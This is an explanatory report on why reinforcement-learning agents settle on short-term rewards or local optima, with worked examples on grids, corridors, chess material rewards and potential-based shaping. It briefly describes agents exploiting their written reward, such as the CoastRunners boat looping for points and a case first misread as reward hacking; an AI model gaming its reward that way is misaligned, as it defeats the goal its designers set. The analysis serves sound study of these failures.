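# Local optima and short-term reward in reinforcement learning: why agents can learn strategies that never reach the goal

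## How a reinforcement learner improves and how it can settle short of the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, and the program's designers decide which events produce it. The program tries actions without being shown the right one and shifts towards those that have earned reward. The method has produced world-champion play at Go, but *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) says that it struggles where simple, intuitive rewards are rare or misleading. On such tasks a program may settle on collecting a small nearby reward and never reach the goal its designers built it for.

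### The parts, in a game of tic-tac-toe

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, introduces the subject with tic-tac-toe against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. The learning program is the *agent*. Each position it may face is a *state*, and placing a mark in an empty square is an *action*. One game is an *episode*. The *reward* is 1 for a winning move and 0 for everything else, so a draw is as bad as a loss. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. For example, an untrained agent might open on each of the nine squares with probability 1/9.

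The agent's task is to make its *return* as large as possible. The return is the total reward of an episode, and designers usually weight later rewards less. They pick a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by γ once for every further step of delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* interprets a discount factor of 0.9 as a 0.1 chance that the agent leaves the game at each step.

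The best policy can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose a reward of 2 lies one step away, a reward of 10 lies twenty steps away, and the agent can have only one of them. At γ = 0.9 the distant reward is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.35, so the agent should take the 2. At γ = 0.99 the distant reward is worth about 8.3, so the agent should go for the 10. An agent that takes the near reward may therefore have solved the problem its designers set, even if they had a different one in mind. This report calls the reward the agent trains on the *written reward* and the outcome its designers want the *actual goal*; in tic-tac-toe they are the same.

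### Two ways to learn from experience

One family of methods learns values. In *Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will collect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices from then on. After each move it sees a reward r and a new state s′, and it shifts the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen:

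$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b}\, Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right)$$

Here b stands for any action available in the new state.

If every estimate starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the first win raises the estimate of the winning move to 0.1. The estimate of the move before it stays at zero until the agent plays that move again and reaches the same position, when it rises to 0.01. The value of a win spreads backwards one move at a time, along lines of play that the agent repeats. Before the first win, every term on the right-hand side is zero, so the agent can play any number of games without changing any estimates. In larger games, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Deep Q-Network for Atari games, which uses an update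 of the same form.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The action probabilities π depend on a set of parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and the simplest such method, REINFORCE, changes them after each episode by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. The return G scales the step, so a high return produces a large step towards repeating the action, and a return of zero changes nothing. Averaged over many episodes, these steps follow the upward slope, or gradient, of the expected return.

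Individual updates can still favour the worse action. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 2. Each time the agent chooses A, the return is positive, so the update makes A more likely and B less likely. The average update still favours B, but an agent that happens to choose A several times in a row will then choose B less often, so the correction takes longer and longer to arrive.

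Both methods learn only from the rewards for moves the agent has made. An untried action in a Q-table keeps its starting estimate, and under REINFORCE it loses probability whenever another action is rewarded. The theorems that guarantee success rely on conditions that an agent stuck on a nearby reward does not meet. Sutton and Barto note that Q-learning converges on the best values only if the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that several policy-gradient methods reach the best policy, but for most of them the speed depends on how well the starting states cover the states that the best policy visits.

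Agents therefore need *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn what they lead to. The simplest method is *epsilon-greedy* choice, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Sutton and Barto tested it on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among the same ten actions with noisy rewards. An agent that never explored found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per step, when 1.55 was possible. With ε = 0.1, the agent usually found the best action, but it could never choose it more than 91% of the time because it kept making random picks.

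A policy-gradient agent explores by drawing actions from its own probabilities, and the danger is that those probabilities harden too early. Designers often add a bonus for *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. Agarwal and colleagues describe the trouble that such terms counteract: at a poor policy that has become nearly certain of its choices, the gradient is vanishingly small. Their own proof uses a harsher penalty, one that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, so it does not vouch for the entropy bonus that practitioners commonly use.

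### How rarely chance finds a long path

Epsilon-greedy choice and entropy bonuses both vary one action at a time. This works when a single lucky action reveals the better reward, but when the goal requires a long sequence of correct actions, their probabilities multiply. If a task offers two choices at each step and requires ten correct choices in a row, a random agent succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. If the task requires twenty correct choices, the agent succeeds about once in a million episodes. A ten-step task with four choices per step has the same odds.

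Training can make these odds worse. Suppose the agent has come to prefer the wrong action at all ten steps, and explores with ε = 0.1. Half of its random picks are also wrong, so it takes the right action with probability 0.05 at each step. It therefore gets all ten steps right once in 20¹⁰ episodes, or roughly ten trillion. The untrained agent reached the goal ten billion times as often.

Real tasks are usually easier than this because many different sequences of actions succeed and most mistakes are recoverable, but an agent may still never find the reward. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm with nine independently controlled joints the task of picking up an object and putting it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, trained for a billion frames without receiving any reward.

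A reward like that one, given rarely and often only at the end, is a *sparse reward*. Sutton and Barto say that an agent with a sparse reward may wander aimlessly for long periods. Designers respond by adding intermediate rewards, which is called *reward shaping*. This produces a *dense reward*, one that arrives at many steps along the way. In an example from Ecoffet and colleagues, a household robot that must find the coffee machine might earn reward for every metre it moves closer. Almost every step then gives it feedback to learn from. But the straight line to the machine may lead into a dead end, and a robot that follows the reward step by step will stay there. Such a reward is *deceptive*, because following it step by step leads away from the strategy with the highest return.

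Sutton and Barto are wary of rewarding subgoals because the agent may never achieve the overall goal. They prefer to leave the reward unchanged and put the designer's knowledge into the agent's initial value estimates, or to start with an easier version of the task and make it harder as the agent improves.

### Local optima and plateaus

A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would earn more. The ten-step task becomes an example once it includes a near reward. Let the agent collect 1 for stopping at the first step, let ten correct steps pay 10, and let any later mistake pay nothing. To keep the policy to a single number, let p be the probability of going on correctly, the same at every step. With no discounting, the expected return is

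$$J(p) = (1-p) + 10\,p^{10}$$

An agent that always stops earns 1, and one that always goes on earns 10. An agent that tosses a coin, with p = 0.5, earns about 0.51. The slope of J is −1 + 100p⁹, which is negative for every p below about 0.6. An agent that starts from the coin-tossing policy and improves in small steps therefore goes on less and less often, until it always stops. It stays there because going on slightly more often would lose a noticeable share of the safe reward and add only a negligible chance of the large one, even though always going on would earn ten times as much.

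Without the safe reward, the expected return is 10p¹⁰. Its slope, 100p⁹, is positive for every p above zero, so continuing more often always raises the return. But the slope is about 0.2 at p = 0.5 and one ten-millionth at p = 0.1. This is a *plateau*, where improvement is possible but the learning signal is too weak to produce it in practice. An agent at p = 0.1 reaches the goal about once in ten billion episodes and gets no reward in the rest.

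Theoretical work has established that a reinforcement learner can be slowed by a plateau or stuck at a local optimum. *Ray Interference* (2019) finds that a plateau delays learning by on the order of 1/ε steps, where ε is the slope at the plateau's flattest point (not the ε of epsilon-greedy choice). On tasks with a long chain of states, that slope can be exponentially small in the length of the chain, a bound that *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) credits to Agarwal and colleagues. The same paper gives an example of a chain with a true local optimum, which arises when the starting states are not varied enough to help with exploration. It notes that earlier work did not seem to have shown this clearly, and had instead presented poor policies with small but nonzero gradients.

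*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that learning can stall even when the agent makes only a single choice among many actions, rather than a long sequence of choices. When every action has its own parameter, gradient ascent on some problems stays at least 0.9 below the best value for a number of iterations proportional to the number of actions. When the actions share features and the agent learns from reweighted records of another policy's choices, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

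An experimenter sees only a learning curve that has gone flat. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even a measured gradient close to zero is ambiguous, because the policy may be nearly optimal or may not have explored. So when practitioners report that an agent is "stuck in a local optimum", they have often observed a plateau, or at least have not ruled one out. More of the same training eventually gets an agent off a plateau, though it may take impractically long. At a true local optimum, small changes to the policy don't improve it, so the agent needs a different kind of experience.

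### Two failures that look alike

In *short-term reward capture*, training settles on behaviour that earns steady nearby reward and no longer produces experience of the goal. The cause may be an *exploration failure*, in which the agent misses a strategy that would earn more under the written reward because it never, or too rarely, experiences that strategy. Or the designers may have given the agent a *misspecified reward*, whose best strategy does not reach the actual goal. Both failures can produce exactly the same behaviour, so observers cannot tell from behaviour alone which one occurred.

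When ten correct steps earn a reward of 10, the agent that always stops is failing to explore. If the reward is 0.5 instead, stopping is the best policy, though the agent behaves the same way. A discount factor of 0.7 has the same effect, because it shrinks a reward of 10 at the tenth step to about 0.4. Machado and colleagues observe that in some Atari games agents can maximise their score by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. Where the loop does maximise the score, as with the circling boat in the racing game CoastRunners, better exploration would only make the agent more reliable at following the loop instead of pursuing the goal.

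One can tell the two apart by comparing the discounted return a goal-reaching strategy would earn under the written reward with the return the agent earns now. The agent never learned such a strategy, so someone else has to supply it. One can compute the best policy directly and check whether it reaches the goal only in a very small task, such as a 25-cell grid with a rewarded pit.

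## A small grid and a corridor, solved exactly

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a browser tool that teaches Q-learning on such a grid. The grid has 25 cells, including two walls and two pits. The agent starts in the top-left cell and has to reach the goal in the bottom-right cell. An episode ends when the agent enters the goal or a pit. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, normally −10 for entering a pit, and −0.1 for any other step, but students can edit these values. The discount factor is 0.95.

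Jueng set the reward for entering a pit to 5 and trained ten agents for 600 episodes each, every one with a different random seed. All ten learned to walk into a pit. When Jueng raised the reward to 20, all ten again walked into a pit. This was the best strategy at a reward of 20, but the agents had missed a better one at 5.

### Checking the agent against the best policy

Jueng told the cases apart by computing the best policy for each set of rewards. The method, *value iteration*, gives every cell a value V(s) of zero and then sweeps over the grid again and again. On each sweep it replaces a cell's value with the best that any of the four moves offers:

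$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

Once the values stop changing, the best move in each cell is the one that gives the maximum. The method needs a map of the grid and a list of its rewards, which the learning agent does not have.

The grid is small enough to check the answer by hand. The shortest path to the goal takes eight steps, of which seven cost 0.1 and the last pays 10:

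$$V_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{6}) + 10 \times 0.95^{7} = -0.603 + 6.983 = 6.380$$

The shortest path to a pit takes four steps. If the pit pays R, that path is worth

$$V_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^{2}) + 0.95^{3} R = -0.285 + 0.8574\,R$$

With a pit reward of 5, the return from walking into the pit is 4.00, below the 6.38 from walking past it, so the agent should walk past. A pit reward of 20 raises the return from the pit to 16.86, so the agent should walk in. The two paths are equally good when the pit reward R = (6.380 + 0.285) / 0.8574 = 7.774.

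After three steps along the edge of the grid, the agent reaches a cell beside a pit. It can step in and collect R, or walk five more steps to the goal. Walking to the goal is worth −0.371 + 8.145 = 7.774, which is the threshold below which the agent should refuse R.

The threshold depends on the discount factor. It would be 9.6 without discounting and 0.44 at γ = 0.5. A pit with a reward of 5 becomes the best destination once the discount factor drops below about 0.85. A designer therefore can't tell from the pit reward alone which kind of failure to expect.

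Jueng admits first misreading the result at 5 as *reward hacking*, the usual name for an agent exploiting a flaw in its written reward. The comparison with the best policy showed that this reading was wrong.

Several moves are often tied for best, so Jueng counts any of them as correct when comparing the two policies. It also matters where the policies differ. In a separate check with the normal pit penalty, Jueng trained agents for 50,000 episodes, and their preferred moves were correct in 98.5% of cells on average. The remaining errors did little harm because they were in cells far from the start that the agents rarely entered. At a pit reward of 5, however, the agents went wrong on the path they walked in every episode.

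### What 600 episodes can show

Jueng reports that with the pits at 5, 100% of training episodes ended in a pit. A pit is half as far from the start as the goal, and entering it ends the episode, so the agent can't keep exploring and find something better.

The goal is then hard to reach. The agents explored with ε = 0.3, and random picks were spread evenly over the four moves, so each move other than the preferred one has a probability of 0.075. If the agent's estimates in all the surrounding cells have come to favour the pit, getting from the cell beside the pit to the goal in five steps takes five such moves in a row, which happens about once in 420,000 attempts. Other routes improve the odds, but 600 episodes is still very few.

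One lucky arrival would not change the policy either. At the tool's default learning rate of 0.3, the first arrival raises the estimate for the final step from zero to 3.0. Turning back from that cell to the nearest pit is worth 4.3, so the policy there would still be to turn back. A second arrival would raise the estimate to 5.1 and change the policy in that one cell, but the higher value would then have to spread back towards the start.

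The failure isn't necessarily permanent. As long as ε stays at 0.3, every move in every cell keeps some chance of being tried, so Q-learning can still find the best values in the long run. The ten runs show that the delay exceeds 600 episodes, but not how long it lasts. The 50,000-episode check can't settle that because its pits carried the normal penalty. Under that penalty, 600 episodes were enough even for agents that moved entirely at random while training, so the rewarded pit caused the delay.

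### A corridor with an early exit

A policy-gradient agent faces a further difficulty because it explores less as its policy comes to favor particular actions. The corridor below is an invented example with simple arithmetic. At the first junction, the agent can take an exit for a reward of 1 or go on. If it goes on, it meets nine more junctions with two choices each. Nine correct choices earn a reward of 10, and any wrong turn ends the episode with no reward. Rewards are not discounted.

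The ten-step task in the previous section was similar, but there a single number set the policy at every step. Here each junction has its own probability. Let π be the probability of going on at the first junction and q the probability of choosing correctly at each later one. Going on is then worth 10q⁹, and the expected return is

$$J = (1-\pi) + \pi \cdot 10\,q^{9}$$

An untrained agent chooses correctly half the time, so going on is worth 10 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.02. The exit is worth 1, about fifty times as much, so learning favours it. If the agent makes each of the nine remaining choices correctly with probability q, going on is worth 10q⁹. This exceeds 1 only when q is above 0.1 to the power 1/9, or about 77.4%, so the agent would have to become fairly good at the rest of the corridor before it had any reason to enter it.

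Policy-gradient methods usually adjust a parameter θ that they convert into a probability, here by π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the return with respect to this parameter is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \pi(1-\pi)\,\left(10\,q^{9} - 1\right)$$

The last factor is the difference in value between going on and leaving. The factor π(1 − π) is largest at π = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

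| Probability of going on | Slope if later choices are coin tosses | Slope if later choices are always right | Average episodes per success with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.245 | +2.25 | 1,024 |
| 10% | −0.088 | +0.81 | 5,120 |
| 1% | −0.0097 | +0.089 | 51,200 |
| 0.1% | −0.00098 | +0.0090 | 512,000 |

With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the agent's probability of going on drops from 50% to 1% in about 110 updates. If the agent then played perfectly at the nine later junctions, going on would be worth ten times as much as exiting, but the gradient towards going on would be 25 times weaker than it would be at 50%.

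The agent has to learn the right moves at the later junctions, and it can practise them only when it goes on. The slope for the parameter at each of these junctions is π · 10q⁹(1 − q). At the start this is about 0.005, one-fiftieth of the push towards the exit, and it shrinks as π falls.

The later choices keep improving because their slopes never reach zero. In a numerical calculation using the exact slopes, the probability of going on falls to roughly one in a hundred billion before the later choices pass 77.4%. The probability then starts to rise, but the agent needs several hundred billion updates in all before it prefers to go on. An agent learning from sampled episodes would almost never receive the reward of 10, so it would have practically nothing to learn from.

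### Convergence theorems and the starting state

Agarwal and colleagues proved that policy gradients have no bad local optima under certain conditions, which seems to contradict the behaviour of the corridor agent. The theorem concerns policies with a separate probability for every action in every state, as in the corridor. It limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one:

$$V^{\star} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\gamma} \times (\text{largest first-order improvement available})$$

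The first-order improvement is the gain predicted from the current slopes for a change to any other policy. If no change has a predicted gain, the right-hand side is zero and the policy must already be the best. But this works only if D is finite. D is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time that the best policy spends in a state to the probability that an episode starts there.

In the corridor, every episode starts at the first junction. The best policy visits nine other junctions where no episode starts, so D is infinite and the inequality gives no useful guarantee. The corridor also has a genuine local optimum. If the agent always exits at the first junction and would choose between its actions with equal probability at later ones, no small change to any of its probabilities raises the return. A policy that computes its probabilities from parameters like θ never reaches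 that point, because no finite parameter gives a probability of exactly zero. Its probability of exiting rises towards one, then falls again after an enormous number of updates.

Now suppose each episode starts at one of the ten junctions, chosen at random. An agent that starts at the last junction needs only one correct choice to collect 10, and it learns that choice quickly. The correct choice at the junction before it then becomes easy to learn, and so on back to the first, where continuing is soon worth far more than exiting. The task and its rewards are unchanged, but D is now at most 10.

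Designers often can't arrange this. Miani, Parton and Romito (2021) point out in *Curious Explorer* that the problem usually determines how episodes begin, but that theorists commonly assume episodes can start in any state. Their method only needs to restart the agent from the usual beginning. It gives the agent an artificial reward for reaching states it has seldom visited, then uses the resulting policies to bring the agent to new starting points. The method improved the exploration of two policy-gradient algorithms on two hard test problems, one of them a chain of junctions with traps.

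That chain comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who used it to show how small the gradient can become. Their agent moves along a row of H + 2 states with up to four actions in each, and only the far end gives a reward. If the chain is long enough and the agent picks the correct action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3) to the power H/4. For H = 1,000, that is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the policy's return is at least 125 below the best possible.

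The bound also covers many of the higher derivatives, which describe how the slope changes, so optimisation methods that use curvature to escape flat regions have almost none to use here. Agarwal and colleagues obtained these figures for exact gradients. An agent that estimates its gradient from sampled episodes would typically get exactly zero.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a restricted start traps an agent permanently. Gradient ascent that begins close enough to a certain poor policy converges to it. In this example, though, every action leaves the agent in the same state, so it can never reach any state other than the one it started in. The paper leaves open whether the same can happen when the states are connected.

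### Slow learning from good starting points

Varied starting states remove the bad local optima but do not guarantee fast learning. Mei and colleagues studied *softmax* policies, which give each action a parameter and make its probability proportional to e raised to that parameter. The corridor's formula for π is the case with two actions. For a softmax policy the slope for action a in state s is

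$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in the state. A(s, a) is the *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour there. Even an excellent action is reinforced only slightly if the agent rarely visits the state or rarely chooses the action.

Mei and colleagues proved that, if episodes can start in every state, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. For a single choice among several actions with one best action, their bound on the shortfall is 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If c is 1%, the bound falls below 0.1 only after 100,000 updates.

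They illustrated the effect with three actions whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In both runs, the agent initially chose the worst action 94% of the time. When the best action started with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the agent came close to the best policy within 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, it took more than 7,000 updates.

The formula explains the difference. In the slow run, the average reward at the start is 0.149, so the slope is 0.05 × 0.751 for the second-best action and 0.01 × 0.851 for the best. The slope for the second-best action is more than four times as large, even though its reward is lower. Soon the agent chooses that action almost always, and the best action has a low probability and an advantage of at most 0.1. The updates used the exact rewards and the task involved no long sequence of choices, but the agent still spent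 thousands of updates favouring the second-best action.

Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. When the agent has nearly settled on the second-best action, its occasional choices of the worst action lower the average reward. The second-best action's reward is then above the average, so the update strengthens that action. In the three-action example, the best action's parameter grows faster than the second-best's only once the agent chooses the best action at least four times as often as the worst.

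Combining self-trapping with a long chain of decisions makes learning slower still. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that softmax policy gradients could be exponentially slow, and Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* by constructing such a task. Episodes are equally likely to start in any state, the untrained agent chooses evenly among at most three actions, and all gradients are exact. The task contains a chain of states in which the agent cannot learn the best action in one state until it has learned the best actions in others. The time needed for each state is at least roughly the time needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ten such steps raise the original time to a power of about 58.

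In theory, several changes to the update avoid the slow phase. Mei and colleagues proved that adding the entropy bonus that practitioners use makes the shortfall shrink exponentially with the number of updates. But the agent then converges on the best policy for the reward plus the bonus, not for the reward alone. In the three-action example, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 would leave it choosing the best action only 73% of the time.

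The *natural policy gradient* rescales each step so that an action's low probability does not slow its learning. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the method needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, where ε is the acceptable shortfall, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why related methods such as PPO succeed in practice. However, the bound assumes exact gradients, and PPO still found no reward on the robot-arm task.

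Mei and Osband weight each term in the update by its advantage and by how unlikely the action was. This reduces the harm done by rare bad actions, and the agent leaves the worse choice much sooner. For tasks with many states, though, they analyse a version that updates every state in every round, which the corridor agent can't do because it rarely reaches the later junctions.

### When states share parameters

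All of these guarantees assume that the agent can change its behaviour in one state without affecting the others. A neural network policy generally can't, because the same weights determine its behaviour in every state. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives a two-state example in which sharing weights creates a true local optimum, even though episodes start in both states.

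The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stays in the left state, 0 for each step it stays in the right state, and 2 each time it crosses between them. It must use the same probability of choosing "right" in both states. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that starts on the left and always chooses "left" has a total discounted penalty of 5. If it chooses "right" once and then goes back to always choosing "left", it crosses twice and the total rises to 6.8. If it always chose "right", the total would be only 2.

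Gradient methods miss the better policy because the gradient reflects the effect of a single departure from the current policy, while the benefit appears only after several in a row. If the agent chooses "right" with a tiny probability δ, it chooses it twice in a row with a probability of about δ², which contributes nothing to the slope at δ = 0. DeWeese and Qu propose drawing a complete policy at random and following it for k steps, so that the update includes the effect of persisting. They prove that their method comes exponentially close to the best fixed policy as k grows.

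*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives a three-action example with shared features in which some starting policies never converge to the best action, whatever constant learning rate is used. Mei and Osband found that their modified update can also stall when states share parameters. In their experiments with a small neural network that classified handwritten digits for reward, the modified update still recovered from bad starting policies faster than the ordinary gradient. A trap that exists in theory therefore need not be common in practice.

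The corridor is hard for policy gradients but easy for some other learners. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms designed to explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve their chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. R-MAX does this by treating every poorly known state as if it gave the highest possible reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains why such methods succeed where random variation fails. An action that brings no immediate reward or information can still be worth taking if it leads to a state where the agent can learn something. In the corridor, an untrained agent has no other reason to pass the exit.

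## Board and resource games: taking material now instead of winning later

In chess, capturing pieces usually helps a player win, so a designer might reward a learning agent for every capture instead of making it wait for a checkmate. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals like this because the agent might learn to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. Captures resemble the early exit in the corridor, except that they often help the agent reach the goal.

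### A queen sacrifice in numbers

In this invented example, a chess agent receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Chess players conventionally count a pawn as 1 unit of material, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. The agent also gains w for each unit it captures and loses w for each unit the opponent captures.

Suppose the agent can either give up its queen to force checkmate or settle for a draw with no more captures. The sacrifice has a return of 1 − 9w and the draw has a return of 0, so the draw gives the higher return once w exceeds 1/9. At w = 0.2, winning this way has a return of −0.8. An agent that takes the draw has then found the best policy for a misspecified reward, so more exploration would not change its choice.

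At w = 0.05, the sacrifice returns 0.55 and is the better choice, but the capture reward still makes the sacrifice harder to learn. Suppose that after giving up its queen, the agent finds the checkmate with probability q and otherwise loses. The sacrifice then has an expected return of 2q − 1 − 9w. Without the capture reward, it beats the draw when q exceeds 50%. At w = 0.05, q must exceed 72.5%. The corridor agent faced a similar threshold.

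Even with a small w, the reward for captures can outweigh the result of the game. The opponent's pieces, excluding the king, total 39 units. At w = 0.06, an agent that captures all of them without losing any of its own but then loses the game earns 1.34, while a quick checkmate without captures earns 1. An agent so far ahead would normally win too, but it would still have a reason to delay checkmate until it had taken every piece.

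### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of T moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

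$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The shaping reward adds each intermediate state's potential when the agent enters that state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Both terms are multiplied by the same power of γ, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's choices don't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

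If the final potential isn't zero, the sum also contains γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on how the game ended. The capture reward above has this flaw. Let the potential be w times the agent's lead in material, with γ = 1. The extra reward for each move is then w times the change in that lead, as before. The theorem also requires a reward term at the end of the game to bring the potential back to zero, and the capture reward leaves it out.

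In the queen sacrifice, the potential falls from 0 to −9w when the agent gives up its queen. Checkmate brings the potential back to 0, which gives the agent a reward of 9w. The total is 1 − 9w + 9w = 1 for any value of w, so the sacrifice is again worth a full win. An agent that wins the opponent's queen and then loses the game also loses the 9w it gained, so its total is −1.

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential differences are the only additions that are safe in general. Any other extra reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to these other rewards, which can teach a simulated bicycle to ride in circles. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies.

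### Early learning may still chase captures

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates equal the potential. If the potential is based on material, the agent therefore learns as if its initial estimate of each position's value were the material there, and it has to correct these estimates wherever they are wrong. Sutton and Barto prefer to set the initial estimates rather than reward subgoals.

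Potential-based shaping can delay an agent's learning of a winning sacrifice. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with every estimate at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, and can checkmate on the move after giving up its queen. With a reward for winning alone, its estimate for the sacrifice rises above zero the second time it plays the two moves. With shaping at w = 0.05, the first try lowers the estimate to −0.045, and it does not rise above zero until the eighth try. At w = 0.2, it takes eighteen tries. Until then, the agent chooses a quiet move with an estimate of zero and plays the sacrifice only when it explores.

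Most winning lines in chess don't require giving up a queen, so a potential based on material will often steer an agent toward winning and speed up learning. The clearest measurement comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players gather armies and try to capture the opponent's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared potential-based shaping with a reward only for winning, using four training runs of each. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo rating points, which corresponds to scoring about 70% against the unshaped agents. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, and the best unshaped agent was ahead of two of the four shaped ones.

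The final agent, rewarded only for winning, trained on about ten times as many frames and reached superhuman play even though its practice games averaged about 730 turns. By contrast, the previous best agent, when trained without shaping, settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and the shaped version won 71.9% of games against it. The two results are compatible if shaping mainly makes up for a small computing budget, but the teams also used different training systems.

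### Material rewards in chess and other board games

In *Alpha-Mini*, Sun and Tan (2021) trained agents to play a chess variant on a 5×5 board, where a player wins by capturing the king. At each step, the agent's reward was the change in its material lead, with a knight worth 300 and the king 60,000. The agents learned with PPO against an opponent that made random legal moves. Sun and Tan varied the discount factor and measured each agent's win rate over 10,000 games.

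| Discount factor | Win rate against a random player |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6% |
| 0.3 | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.2% |
| 0.7 | 41.5% |
| 0.9 | 55.6% |

The best agent was short-sighted. With its discount factor of 0.3, capturing the king five steps later is worth 60,000 × 0.3⁵, or about 146, less than half the value of taking a knight immediately. The agent with a factor of 0.7 valued the same capture at about 10,000 but did worse than a random player, who wins 52.7% of games as white against another random player. Sun and Tan suggest that their agents had not trained for long and that taking pieces at once works well against an opponent who often fails to recapture.

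A stronger opponent could punish such captures, so the result is weak evidence for material rewards in general. The game was also won by capturing the most valuable piece, so the immediate reward for captures was closer to the goal than in ordinary chess. Sun and Tan did not train a comparison agent rewarded only for winning.

In another experiment, Sun and Tan first trained the network to evaluate positions from random play. The agent's reward then peaked after 6,000 steps instead of 16,000, but fell quickly afterwards. They suggest that this pretraining may have started the agent in a "local minimum". However, an agent at a local optimum should stay there, so a reward that rises and then collapses points more towards unstable training. Sun and Tan also mention poor generalisation.

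A chess agent can learn the value of material without any reward for it. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) studied agents that played on small boards and learned mostly from checkmates they first delivered by accident. The agent on a 4×5 board soon developed an internal representation of which side had more material. When players move almost at random, the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to deliver checkmate by chance. The agent also learned to represent whether a player had a guaranteed win.

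Material is an imperfect guide to a game's result. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compared two ways to estimate the outcome of games that the program had cut short. Across 2,282 positions, searching ahead was modestly more accurate than counting material, with a Brier error of 0.444 compared with 0.491. The Brier error is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual result, so lower is better.

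The same project also had a failure that involved no capture reward. To save computing time, an earlier version left the last part of very long games out of its main training data and searched those positions less deeply. The agent then had little practice at turning an advantage into a win, so more games reached the length limit, including 27–32% of games in the worst period. The program estimated the results of these games with a shallow search, and 36–38% of its training positions had such an estimate instead of a real result. These poor estimates made the agent even worse at finishing games, so the problem sustained itself.

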